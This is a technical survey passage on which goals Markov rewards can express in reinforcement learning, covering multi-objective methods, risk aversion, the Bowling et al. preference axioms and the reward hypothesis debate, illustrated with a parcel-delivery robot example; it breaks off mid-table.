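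Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a taxi problem with two queues of passengers. It scored 7.56 on the geometric mean of the returns, against 6.41 for the best alternative and 0 for an equally weighted sum. On the smaller of the two returns, it scored 3.00, lower than the 4.07 for a policy that spent half the time on each queue. The tests used coarser rounding than the guarantee requires, which may explain RAVI's poor result on this measure.

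For problems too large for such a table, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, 2026) train a neural network to predict the distribution of future returns for each action. The agent adds its running total to every possible return, applies u, and averages the results. They state that the method converges to an optimal policy if γK < 1, where K limits how fast u can change with the returns.

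This theorem cannot be right as printed. Halving a utility function halves K without changing how policies are ranked, so a condition on K alone makes little sense. For example, K = 1/2 for a single objective with u(x) = x/2. If two estimates of the future return differ by a constant, one update multiplies the difference in utility by γ, but the theorem implies a factor of at most γ/2.

The tests are better evidence for the method. After 100,000 steps on Four-Room, with the product of three returns as the utility, it scored 10.1, while two earlier methods scored about 0.6 each. The method still scales poorly because the number of return combinations to predict also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 21 values per objective, Chouaki and colleagues' method must predict 441 combinations for two objectives and 9,261 for three.

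### Risk aversion with a single reward

An agent may need to remember its past rewards even when it has only one objective. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed return of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the outcome. With the square root, the guaranteed option is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. If the agent has already collected 100, applying the same function to the total gives 10.25 for the guaranteed option and 10.27 for the gamble, so the best choice depends on past rewards.

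When the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer cannot build the caution into a new Markov reward by making the new return a concave function of the old one. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 shows that if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The two rewards therefore rank gambles in the same order too. The theorem excludes the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists commonly use for risk aversion.

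Suppose three actions give rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the designer makes the scale concave by reducing the 2 to 1.5. With γ = 0.5, receiving 2 once and then 0 forever gives an original return of 2, and so does receiving 1 forever. Under the new rewards, the same two runs have returns of 1.5 and 2. The new return can't be a function of the old one, because these runs have equal old returns but different new ones.

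The proof uses ties of this kind to determine the reward up to rescaling. In a run that uses only two state-action pairs, step t adds γᵗ to the discounted visits of one pair or the other, much as each binary digit adds either a power of one half or nothing. If γ is at least 0.5, these choices can split the discounted visits in any proportion. Every original reward therefore produces enough ties between runs that only rescaled copies of it preserve them all.

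Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a lower limit on γ. It does, although the limit may be below 0.5. With γ = 0.1, all later rewards together are too small to outweigh a difference at an earlier step. The scales 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 1.5 therefore rank every pair of runs the same way, by the first step at which the runs differ, even though the scales are not rescaled copies of each other. Designers rarely use such a low discount factor, so the exception matters little in practice.

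The theorem also covers sequences that a given environment may never produce. If only one path leads to each state, as in a tree, the state determines what the agent has collected, and the designer can choose final rewards that give any function of the return. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not work elsewhere. Adding the running total to the state avoids both problems, because the change in utility depends only on the total and the latest reward.

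### Objectives with different discount rates

Even a plain sum can need history if its objectives have different discount factors, as with Pitis's agent that keeps putting off work. Its discount factors are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so a single day of each has these values, seen from day 0:

| Day | Value of playing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
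| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

Playing is worth more on day 0, and working is worth more from day 1 on. An agent that restarts its valuation each morning treats every day as day 0, so it never starts work.

Some algebra shows why no fixed weights solve this. Objective i has value Vᵢ = Rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ′, where Vᵢ′ is its value from the next step on. The weighted sum is then

Σ wᵢVᵢ = Σ wᵢRᵢ + Σ wᵢγᵢVᵢ′.

In an ordinary decision process with one discount factor γ and the same weights at the next step, the last term would be γ Σ wᵢVᵢ′. If the values Vᵢ′ can vary independently, this requires wᵢγᵢ = wᵢγ for every objective, so every objective with a non-zero weight must have the discount factor γ.

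Pitis derives the same equations from conditions on preferences. Each objective and the overall preference must follow expected utility theory. Today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match the preferences held tomorrow, and options that are equally good under every objective must be equally good overall. He proves that no overall preference can meet all these conditions if the objectives may have any discount factors and each objective has some influence.

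He fixes this by letting the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of objective i by γᵢ/γ. With γ = 0.9, it multiplies the weight on play by 0.556 each day, so the weighted reward for a day of play is 0.5, then 0.278, then 0.154, while the reward for work stays at 0.3. The agent plays once and then works, as it planned to.

This is much easier than tracking accumulated rewards. With constant discount factors, the weights depend only on how much time has passed, so the agent needs a clock but no reward sensors. If the discount factors vary with the state or action, the agent needs to store one extra number per objective.

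Under the repair, the agent also follows the preferences of day 0 on every later day. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to 0.003, even if the person the agent works for would by then enjoy a day off. Pitis argues that an agent should not be bound to old preferences. He proposes moving the weights part of the way back towards their current starting values at each step, and tests this on an agent that gradually comes to value one day of play in every ten. With one setting, the agent plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. Valued from day 0, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for working forever after the first day.

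## Sets of acceptable policies that no scalar reward picks out

The goals so far have been rules for comparing returns, but a designer can also state a goal by listing the acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues prove that for some of these lists, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one. Their main counterexample has only two states and two actions.

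### Opposite actions in two places

Suppose the parcel robot serves two floors and starts on the lower one. At each stop it either idles or carries parcels, and either way it then moves to the other floor. The owner wants it to carry parcels on exactly one floor, so that the other stays quiet, but doesn't mind which.

With γ = 0.9, the lower floor gets 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26 discounted visits and the upper floor gets 4.74. If each policy's name gives its action on the lower floor and then on the upper one, the four deterministic policies have these occupancy measures:

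| Policy | Lower, idle | Lower, carry | Upper, idle | Upper, carry | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle–carry | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | Yes |
| Carry–idle | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | Yes |
| Idle–idle | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | No |
| Carry–carry | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | No |

In every column, the two acceptable policies have the same total as the two unacceptable ones. Every Markov reward therefore gives

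J(idle–carry) + J(carry–idle) = J(idle–idle) + J(carry–carry).

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward meets even the looser version of the standard, in which the acceptable policies may have different returns.

This cancellation depends on the robot changing floors whatever it does, but Abel and colleagues show that the task is inexpressible whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. Any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state, and such an improvement never lowers its return from the start. Changing either acceptable policy on one floor gives an unacceptable policy, which must have a lower return if the reward expresses the task, so both acceptable policies must already be optimal. But then idling and carrying are both optimal on each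 floor, which makes all four policies optimal, including the unacceptable ones.

### Mixing the actions of acceptable policies

Larger environments have the same problem. Abel and colleagues describe a robot that should go all the way around an obstacle in a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its current square doesn't show that.

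Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for the strict version of the standard, in which the acceptable policies are the only optimal ones. A suitable reward exists if and only if the designer can list the permitted actions in each state separately and accept every policy that sticks to them. If such lists exist, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others works. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same optimal action values, so any action that is best in a state stays best whichever optimal policy the agent follows elsewhere. (The condition holds if "optimal" means optimal from every state, since an agent can behave badly in a state it never reaches without losing any return.)

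The task "always go in the same direction" fails this test because all four directions would have to be acceptable in each square, and the agent could then turn at every step.

### A state the agent never visits

Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues involves a choice the agent never has to make. Suppose the robot always stays on the ground floor, but its owner accepts only a policy that would turn left in the basement. An otherwise identical policy that would turn right there has the same occupancy measure, so every Markov reward gives both the same return.

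This is a weaker objection to scalar rewards, because the two policies produce identical runs, so the owner could never tell them apart. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, whereas the opposite-actions task violates one of their axioms.

If someone could one day carry the robot down to the basement, the owner might still care what it does there, and the model should include that possibility. If the robot has any chance of starting in the basement, the two policies have different occupancy measures, and a reward of 0 for the prescribed actions and −1 for the others makes the acceptable policy the only optimal one.

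### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes an environment and a list of acceptable deterministic policies. It either returns a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or reports that none exists.

1. Find the "fringe", which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and the fringe policies.
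3. Treat the reward for each state-action pair as an unknown. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return and every fringe policy to have a return at least ε lower.
4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need some limit on their size, because doubling them doubles ε.) If the largest ε is above 0, the solution is a suitable reward. Otherwise there is none.

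In the two-floor task, the fringe consists of idle–idle and carry–carry. Adding their two constraints gives

J(idle–idle) + J(carry–carry) + 2ε ≤ J(idle–carry) + J(carry–idle).

The returns on the two sides are equal, so ε can't be above 0 and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The same single-state improvements let the algorithm ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe. A series of these improvements can turn any such policy into an optimal one, which is acceptable. The policy just before the series enters the acceptable set must be in the fringe, and because each step is an improvement, the starting policy can't score higher than that one.

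This saves a lot of work. With 20 states and four actions, there are more than a trillion deterministic policies, but two acceptable policies have at most 120 fringe policies between them. The paper's bound on the number of fringe policies, the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, would give only 8 here because it leaves out the number of states. The corrected bound is still small enough for the algorithm to run in polynomial time.

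The rewards must be free to take any value. Deciding whether a reward limited to the values 0 and 1 can satisfy a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that a designer can also learn from a negative answer that the state leaves out something the task needs. If the robot's state included what it did on the previous floor, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite would express the owner's goal.

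The algorithm can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their constraints. Abel and colleagues prove that such a reward may not exist even if the task is expressible in each environment separately. In their example, the action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it in the other, so the same policy makes the agent stay in different states. A reward for being in a particular state can't favour that policy in both environments. The example works only because the reward isn't allowed to depend on the action. A reward of 0 for the prescribed actions and −1 for the others would express the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar cases exist for rewards that do depend on the action.

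### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies to find out how common inexpressible tasks are. They used environments with four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and sets of two policies, except when varying one of these settings. They drew 200 sets for each data point and tested both the strict and the looser version of the standard.

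The share of tasks that a reward could express was below 100% in nearly all cases. It fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew and as the policies in a set differed more from one another. In many cases, a reward could make all the acceptable policies better than the rest but could not make them all optimal. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

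Two policies meet Skalse and Abate's condition only if they differ in exactly one state, because if they differed in more, swapping their actions in one of those states would create a third policy. The default setting has four states and three actions, which gives 81 deterministic policies, and each differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state. If every policy visits every state, only one in ten random pairs is therefore expressible. The condition also explains why pairs are less often expressible when their policies differ more.

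Abel and colleagues take the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases. That is true of random sets of policies, but the experiment can't show how often the problem arises in practice, because designers don't choose acceptable policies at random. Two random policies usually have little in common, whereas a designer may accept two policies because they differ only in a detail that doesn't matter.

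A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward the algorithm produces. The environment was a small grid with a goal and a fire, where each move slipped sideways with probability 0.35. Under the two acceptable policies, which were very cautious, an agent next to the fire steered at right angles to its direction of travel and relied on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs, agents trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of these policies. Agents that received the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned policies slightly further from the acceptable ones. The faster learning is unsurprising, since the algorithm had computed the designed reward from the acceptable policies.

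### Several rewards with thresholds

A designer can express the two-floor task with two rewards and a minimum return for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives idling a reward of (0, 0) and the other action (1, −1). For the robot, the second pair could represent one unit of work done and one unit of battery charge used. A policy is acceptable if its expected returns are at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second.

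| Policy | Work return | Battery return | Work at least 2? | Battery at least −8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle–idle | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Idle–carry | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes | Yes |
| Carry–idle | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes | Yes |
| Carry–carry | 10 | −10 | Yes | No |

Idle–idle fails the first test because its work return of 0 is below the minimum of 2, and carry–carry fails the second because it uses too much charge. Only the two acceptable policies pass both tests.

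If transitions are deterministic, this result occurs only when both actions always move the agent to the other state. If idling kept the robot in place, for example, idle–carry would never leave the lower floor and would earn (0, 0).

The two rewards are exact opposites, so the thresholds together require a work return between 2 and 8. The example doesn't depend on having two separate goals, because the designer can set both an upper and a lower limit on the work return, whereas maximising a weighted sum pushes the robot to one extreme. With weight w on work and 1 − w on battery, each carrying step is worth 2w − 1, so the robot always carries if w is above 0.5 and always idles if w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all four policies tie.

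Miura also proves that, in general, a single reward with one threshold can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when the convex hulls of their occupancy measures do not meet. The convex hull of a set of occupancy measures contains all their mixtures. If such a reward exists, every mixture of acceptable policies reaches the threshold and every mixture of unacceptable ones falls short, so the hulls can't share a point. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, a flat boundary fits between them, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the reward. In the two-floor task, the four occupancy measures are the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable policies at opposite corners. The hulls are the two diagonals, which cross in the middle, so no single reward and threshold can separate the policies.

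With several rewards, the condition is easier to meet. No unacceptable policy can lie in the convex hull of the acceptable ones, but that hull can overlap with the hull of the unacceptable ones. A separate reward can then set a boundary that excludes each unacceptable policy, so the designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. Deterministic policies always meet this condition if no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one, because each lies at a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures and can't be a mixture of others.

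Even several Markov rewards with thresholds can fail to pick out the acceptable policies when some policies are random. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every stop has the same occupancy measure as an even mix of idle–carry and carry–idle. If the owner accepts those two policies but rejects the coin-tossing one because it disturbs both floors, Markov rewards with thresholds cannot exclude it while allowing the other two, however many are used.

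Miura's test for a single reward is less strict than requiring every acceptable policy to be optimal. Suppose the owner accepts every policy except carry–carry. With a reward of −1 for carrying and 0 for idling, the acceptable policies have returns of 0, −4.74 and −5.26, and carry–carry has a return of −10. A threshold of −6 separates them, so this reward passes Miura's test. But no Markov reward makes only the three acceptable policies optimal. They would need equal returns, and by the equation for the two-floor task, carry–carry would then have the same return and be optimal too.

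Passing a threshold also doesn't guarantee that an agent that maximises the reward will behave acceptably, because Miura's two groups need not include every policy. If the owner lists only idle–carry as acceptable and only idle–idle as unacceptable, a reward of 1 for carrying and a threshold of 2 separate them. But an agent that maximises this reward chooses carry–carry, which is in neither group.

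## Which assumption about preferences each counterexample breaks

No single Markov reward can express minimum averages, strict priorities or opposite actions on two floors, but the reasons differ. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express preferences exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Each of the three goals must therefore break at least one of these conditions or one of the theorem's assumptions.

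### Five conditions for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, where a history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did. Because policies and environments can be random, the preferences must also rank lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several histories. The environment determines which lotteries the agent can bring about but does not affect the preferences.

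Four of the conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In the examples, a history is a day that the parcel robot spends in one of its modes.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The owner can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good | The owner can rank a Fast day against a Slow day |
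| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | An owner who ranks Fast above Balanced and Balanced above Slow ranks Fast above Slow |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportions, does not change their order | An owner who prefers Fast to Balanced also prefers a coin toss between Fast and Slow to one between Balanced and Slow |
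| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B | If Balanced ranks between Fast and Slow, some chance of Fast, with Slow otherwise, is exactly as good as Balanced |

These four axioms already guarantee a utility function u whose expected value ranks all lotteries correctly. A designer can turn u into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the change in the utility of the history so far. That reward generally depends on the whole history, so it isn't Markov.

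The fifth axiom, temporal indifference, removes this dependence. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed in front of every history. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. Suppose t is an hour at the charger, A is a long delivery round and B is a short one. The first lottery gives an even chance of charging and then doing the long round, or doing the short round without charging. The second gives an even chance of charging and then doing the short round, or doing the long round without charging. Both contain the same events with the same probabilities, and they differ only in which round the charging delays. If γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires the owner to be indifferent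 between them. A smaller γ(t) makes later events matter less, but by the same factor for every pair of continuations.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ give

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. The discount may vary from step to step, so the theorem allows more than the fixed discount factor in Skalse and Abate's results.

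The reward follows from the axioms if we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define r(t) as the utility of the history that contains only t. The fifth axiom, with A = h and B = the empty history, then gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) × u(h), which is the required equation. The current version of the paper includes a formalisation of this derivation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation does not establish whether people's goals satisfy the axioms.

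Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for computing the reward from the owner's comparisons. It finds the utility of each step by searching for break-even probabilities, then finds the discount by comparing a step taken once with the same step taken twice. If one delivery is worth 10 and two in a row are worth 19, the discount is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. As printed, the formula divides by the step's reward, so it fails when that reward is 0. The designer can avoid this by following the step with a different one whose reward isn't 0.

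### Why a minimum average breaks two axioms

Suppose the robot's owner wants the highest mean performance with a mean battery level of at least 3, and ranks every policy that misses this minimum below every policy that meets it. The modes are again Fast (10, 0), Slow (0, 10) and Balanced (4, 4).

| Mode | On its own | After an even mix with Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (4, 4), meets the minimum | (2, 7), meets the minimum |
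| Fast | (10, 0), misses the minimum | (5, 5), meets the minimum |

Balanced is preferred to Fast when the two are compared on their own. When each is mixed evenly with Slow, Slow's spare battery charge makes up for Fast's shortfall, so both mixtures meet the minimum. The mixture with Fast is then preferred because it has higher performance, which reverses the original order and violates independence.

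Continuity fails as well. Using Fast 70% of the time and Slow 30% gives (7, 3), which just meets the minimum. This policy is better than Balanced, and Balanced is better than Fast, so continuity requires some mix of the 70–30 policy and Fast to be exactly as good as Balanced. But if the robot switches to Fast with any probability ε > 0, its mean battery level falls to 3(1 − ε), which is below the minimum. Every such mix is therefore worse than Balanced, and none ties with it.

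Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a small two-action environment. As printed, their continuity example treats a history as infeasible, but their independence example requires it to be feasible. The robot example still shows that the conclusion is right.

Independence fails here because the battery minimum applies to an average. Suppose the owner instead scores each day separately, giving −1 if the battery ends below 3 and the day's performance otherwise. Balanced then scores 4, Slow 0 and Fast −1. If each is mixed evenly with Slow, Balanced scores 2 and Fast −0.5, so Balanced still ranks above Fast. The owner is now ranking by expected utility, and such a ranking always satisfies the first four axioms.

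### Matching the other cases to the axioms

The same tests apply to the other counterexamples. Bowling and colleagues identify which assumptions break in the opposite-actions task and in the example with a state the agent never visits. Similar calculations identify the broken assumptions in the rest.

| Goal | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| A minimum on an expected return | Independence and continuity |
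| The highest possible value of the smaller expected return | Independence |
| Strict priority for one objective | Continuity |
| Opposite actions on two floors | Temporal indifference |
| The smaller return, judged separately for each run | Temporal indifference |
| A sum of objectives with different discount factors | Temporal indifference |
| A particular choice in a state the agent never visits | The assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce |

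Under independence, a mix of two equally good options is as good as either one. MaxMin on expected returns ranks Fast and Slow equally but ranks an even mix of them above both, which violates independence.

Strict priority for performance satisfies independence but violates continuity. Balanced ranks below the 40–60 mix of Fast and Slow, but any added chance of Fast puts it ahead, so no mix of the two ties with Balanced.

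In the opposite-actions task, the owner wants the robot to idle upstairs if it has carried parcels downstairs, and to carry parcels upstairs if it has idled downstairs. Under temporal indifference, an earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but never reverse it. The contradiction appears only when both earlier actions are compared. Bowling and colleagues discuss just one of them, which isn't quite enough, because an owner who always preferred idling upstairs would also want the robot to idle there after carrying parcels downstairs.

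A utility of 1 for opposite actions and 0 for matching ones satisfies the other four axioms, so adding the previous action to the state is enough to repair the task. Pitis's procrastinating agent shows the same kind of reversal, since it prefers play today but work tomorrow.

Different forms of risk aversion can break different axioms. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total return satisfies the first four axioms and generally fails only temporal indifference. Bowling and colleagues also attribute the failure of a penalty on the variance of returns to temporal indifference, and suggest adding information to the state. This can make the best policy in their example optimal, but a variance penalty also breaks independence. With a penalty of twice the variance, a certain return of 0 and a coin toss between 0 and 1 both score 0. An even mix of the two gives a return of 1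 a quarter of the time and scores −0.125, while independence requires it to rank equally with them. Adding information to the state therefore can't make expected reward reproduce the whole ranking.

Skalse and Abate also consider "modal" goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One such goal is that a robot should always be able to return to its charger. The robot could have the same history in two buildings even if a door has locked behind it in only one of them. Preferences over histories can't differ between these cases, so the goal is outside the theorem's scope and the axioms don't apply to it.

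In a building the designer knows, an ordinary reward is enough, because the designer can list the places the robot can't return from and penalise it for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal reward and any given environment, some ordinary reward matches the modal one, but that no single ordinary reward matches it in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. They consider the list of places a poor substitute, since reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know.

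### Strict priority needs a second number

Preferences that violate continuity can still be represented by expected utility. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that completeness, transitivity and independence are enough for a utility made up of several numbers, compared in order as in a dictionary. His theorem does not say how many numbers are needed. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a case that needs exactly two.

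Suppose any chance of a certain outcome, such as the robot injuring someone, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Suppose also that continuity holds among the safe outcomes, and that the owner isn't indifferent between all of them. Mixing the best safe day with any chance of injury gives something worse than the worst safe day, so no mix of the two is exactly as good as a safe day ranked between them. This violates continuity across the full set of outcomes, so the expected value of a single number can't represent the owner's preferences.

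Two numbers per outcome are enough to represent these preferences. We assign (0, its ordinary utility) to a safe outcome and (−1, 0) to the unsafe one. The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is the negative of its probability of injury, and the second matters only when two lotteries have the same probability of injury. If one route has a 0.1% chance of injury and a utility of 10 when nothing goes wrong, its expected utility is (−0.001, 9.99). A route with half the risk and a utility of 2 has an expected utility of (−0.0005, 1.999), so it is preferred.

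For longer tasks, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom under which past events do not affect preferences about the future. Suppose a safe step with reward r comes before a continuation that stays safe with probability q and has a second entry of u₂. The whole sequence then has the utility

(q − 1, q × r + γ × u₂).

The reward r counts only in proportion to q because an injury later in the run is just as bad no matter how much the robot earned before it.

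In a finite problem with strict priorities, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is still optimal from every starting state. The agent can find it by choosing, in each state, the action whose long-term value comes first in the dictionary order. Constrained problems lack these properties, as Szepesvári's two-state example showed. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to independence, which strict priority satisfies and constraints violate. If independence holds, tossing a coin to choose between two policies is never better than following the better one.

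Their theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 for every entry, but the safety model does not discount the probability of injury. The conclusion still holds for that model if the agent discounts the second entry. In each state, the agent can discard every action that lowers the best achievable probability of staying safe. Choosing among the remaining actions is then an ordinary discounted problem.

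When a zero-risk policy exists, strict priority gives the same result as a constraint that limits risk to zero. When none exists, no policy satisfies the constraint, but strict priority still selects a policy with the lowest risk. Under strict priority, a robot whose every journey carries a one-in-a-billion risk of injury would never leave its charger. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-off may be less common in practice.

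### Are preferences that break the axioms irrational?

In some psychology experiments, people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer this objection by saying that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes the goal can be rationally expressed. That answer covers people who fail to do what they want, but it doesn't cover a minimum average battery level, because that requirement is part of the goal itself.

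Preferences that violate temporal indifference can still be rational in the ordinary sense. An owner who wants opposite actions on the two floors ranks lotteries consistently, and an expected utility represents that ranking. The axiom determines only whether a reward can represent the preferences without depending on the history.

Independence is easier to defend as a requirement of rationality, because violating it can lead people to abandon their own plans. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot must run Slow or its owner may choose the mode. Before the toss, the owner plans to choose Fast, because that averages (5, 5), while choosing Balanced averages (2, 7). If the owner wins the toss and then applies the minimum to the rest of the day alone, Fast falls short of it, so the owner switches to Balanced. Switching every time gives an average of (2, 7), which is worse by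 the owner's own rule. An owner who keeps counting the days when the robot runs Slow can stick to the plan and avoid this loss.

Sometimes a mix describes how a fleet is divided rather than a gamble. A company with 1,000 robots could run 700 on Fast and 300 on Slow and meet its average battery target every day. Its preferences about the whole fleet's behavior can satisfy independence. But if every robot learns separately from the same Markov reward, that reward can make the 70–30 split optimal only when Fast and Slow tie. The battery target breaks independence for a single robot without any error by the company, because each probability in the mix stands for a share of the fleet.

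*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, a 2026 paper on policies with an entropy bonus, applies independence only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. A preference for acting randomly then no longer violates the axiom. The minimum average still does, because the order of Fast and Balanced also reverses when the environment tosses the coin.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether goals should have to satisfy the axioms. They doubt completeness because some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. They cite the Allais paradox against independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89%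 chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

The paper goes too far when it says independence rules out risk-sensitive goals in general, since maximizing the expected square root of the return is risk-sensitive and satisfies independence. The Allais choices show how people behave, and some people might revise them after seeing the comparison. The fleet example is a better reason to doubt that every violation of independence is a mistake.

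### Is the reward hypothesis false?

Skalse and Abate first presented their results in 2022 under the title *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, and claimed to disprove the hypothesis with natural examples. The later version has a milder title and concludes that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in the classes it studies. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or refuting it.

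The two positions hardly differ mathematically. Skalse and Abate say their results might in principle follow from the axioms, although deriving them that way could be harder than proving them directly. They find the axioms difficult to use in practice and describe their own work as a study of the practical consequences. The remaining disagreement is about Sutton's phrase "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". People can surely have a minimum average battery level as a goal. If the reward must be Markov and rank every policy correctly, the hypothesis is false as a claim about all goals, and Bowling and colleagues' theorem gives the class of goals for which it is true.

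The conclusion is weaker if the designer may add information to the state. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent and computes the reward from those observations. Adding a record of past actions or accumulated returns to the state removes many of the counterexamples that break only temporal indifference, but it does not help with goals that break independence or continuity.

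Vamplew and colleagues respond to *Reward is Enough*, by Silver and colleagues, that evolution may select for reproductive success alone, but the animals it produces have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. They argue that no single reward could combine these drives, partly because an animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days.

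The existence of many drives does not show that a single reward is inadequate. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) points out that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and that the state can include whatever changes their importance, such as how hungry an animal is. A stronger practical argument for keeping the rewards separate, from Vamplew and colleagues, is that an agent that has learned about each one can adapt quickly when its priorities change.

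Hamidi and Deacon attribute the difficulty to the form of the drives. Body temperature and blood acidity have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds and gains nothing by maximising them. Hamidi and Deacon model such a goal as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget, which is a constrained decision process and can break independence. Their argument depends on this budget, which limits average risk. A lethal limit applies to each life separately, and a safe average does not help an animal that overheats today. Assigning death a utility of 0 and survival a utility equal to the amount of food gathered would respect independence.

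Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution breaks completeness, because no common scale ranks grass against grasshoppers. This is a less convincing objection to the reward hypothesis, since completeness concerns how one agent or designer ranks outcomes. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if nobody can say whether grasshoppers are better than grass. Hamidi and Deacon say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms.

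Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions express the same goal if they produce the same preferences. On this view, Bowling and colleagues' theorem describes what one language, Markov rewards, can express. Abel and Ho list constraints, strict priorities, "good enough" thresholds and average reward as richer languages. However, the theorem covers average reward by allowing a discount of 1, so whether average reward is richer depends on which forms of discounting count as part of the language of Markov rewards.

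In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári distinguishes the claim that one reward suffices for every problem from the advice to concentrate on single-reward problems because that is the fastest way to make progress. He thinks constraints count against the claim, but he defends the advice. Single-reward methods can be used within a method for constrained problems, where one process improves the policy for the current weights while another keeps adjusting the weights. He recommends giving priority to understanding simpler problems thoroughly, though in moderation, because good research also works at the edge of what is possible.

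## What is left without weights: a partial ordering

A single reward ranks any two policies, though it may rank them equally. Without weights, the parcel robot's owner can rank one policy above another only when the first dominates the second, meaning that it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. None of Fast (10, 0), Slow (0, 10) and Balanced (4, 4) dominates another, so the owner cannot rank them.

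A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. There may then be no optimal policy, and here no mode is at least as good as both of the others. Roijers and colleagues point out that in an ordinary decision process, one policy's value from a given state is always greater than, less than or equal to another's. This is not guaranteed when rewards are vectors.

### How fast dominance runs out

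Suppose two policies have random scores on d objectives, and that the scores are independent and continuous, so ties never happen. Each policy wins on any one objective with probability 1/2, so it wins on all of them with probability 2⁻ᵈ. Either policy could be the one that dominates, which gives

P(neither dominates) = 1 − 2 × 2⁻ᵈ = 1 − 2¹⁻ᵈ.

| Objectives | Chance that neither of two policies dominates | Expected number undominated among 1,000 policies |
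|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
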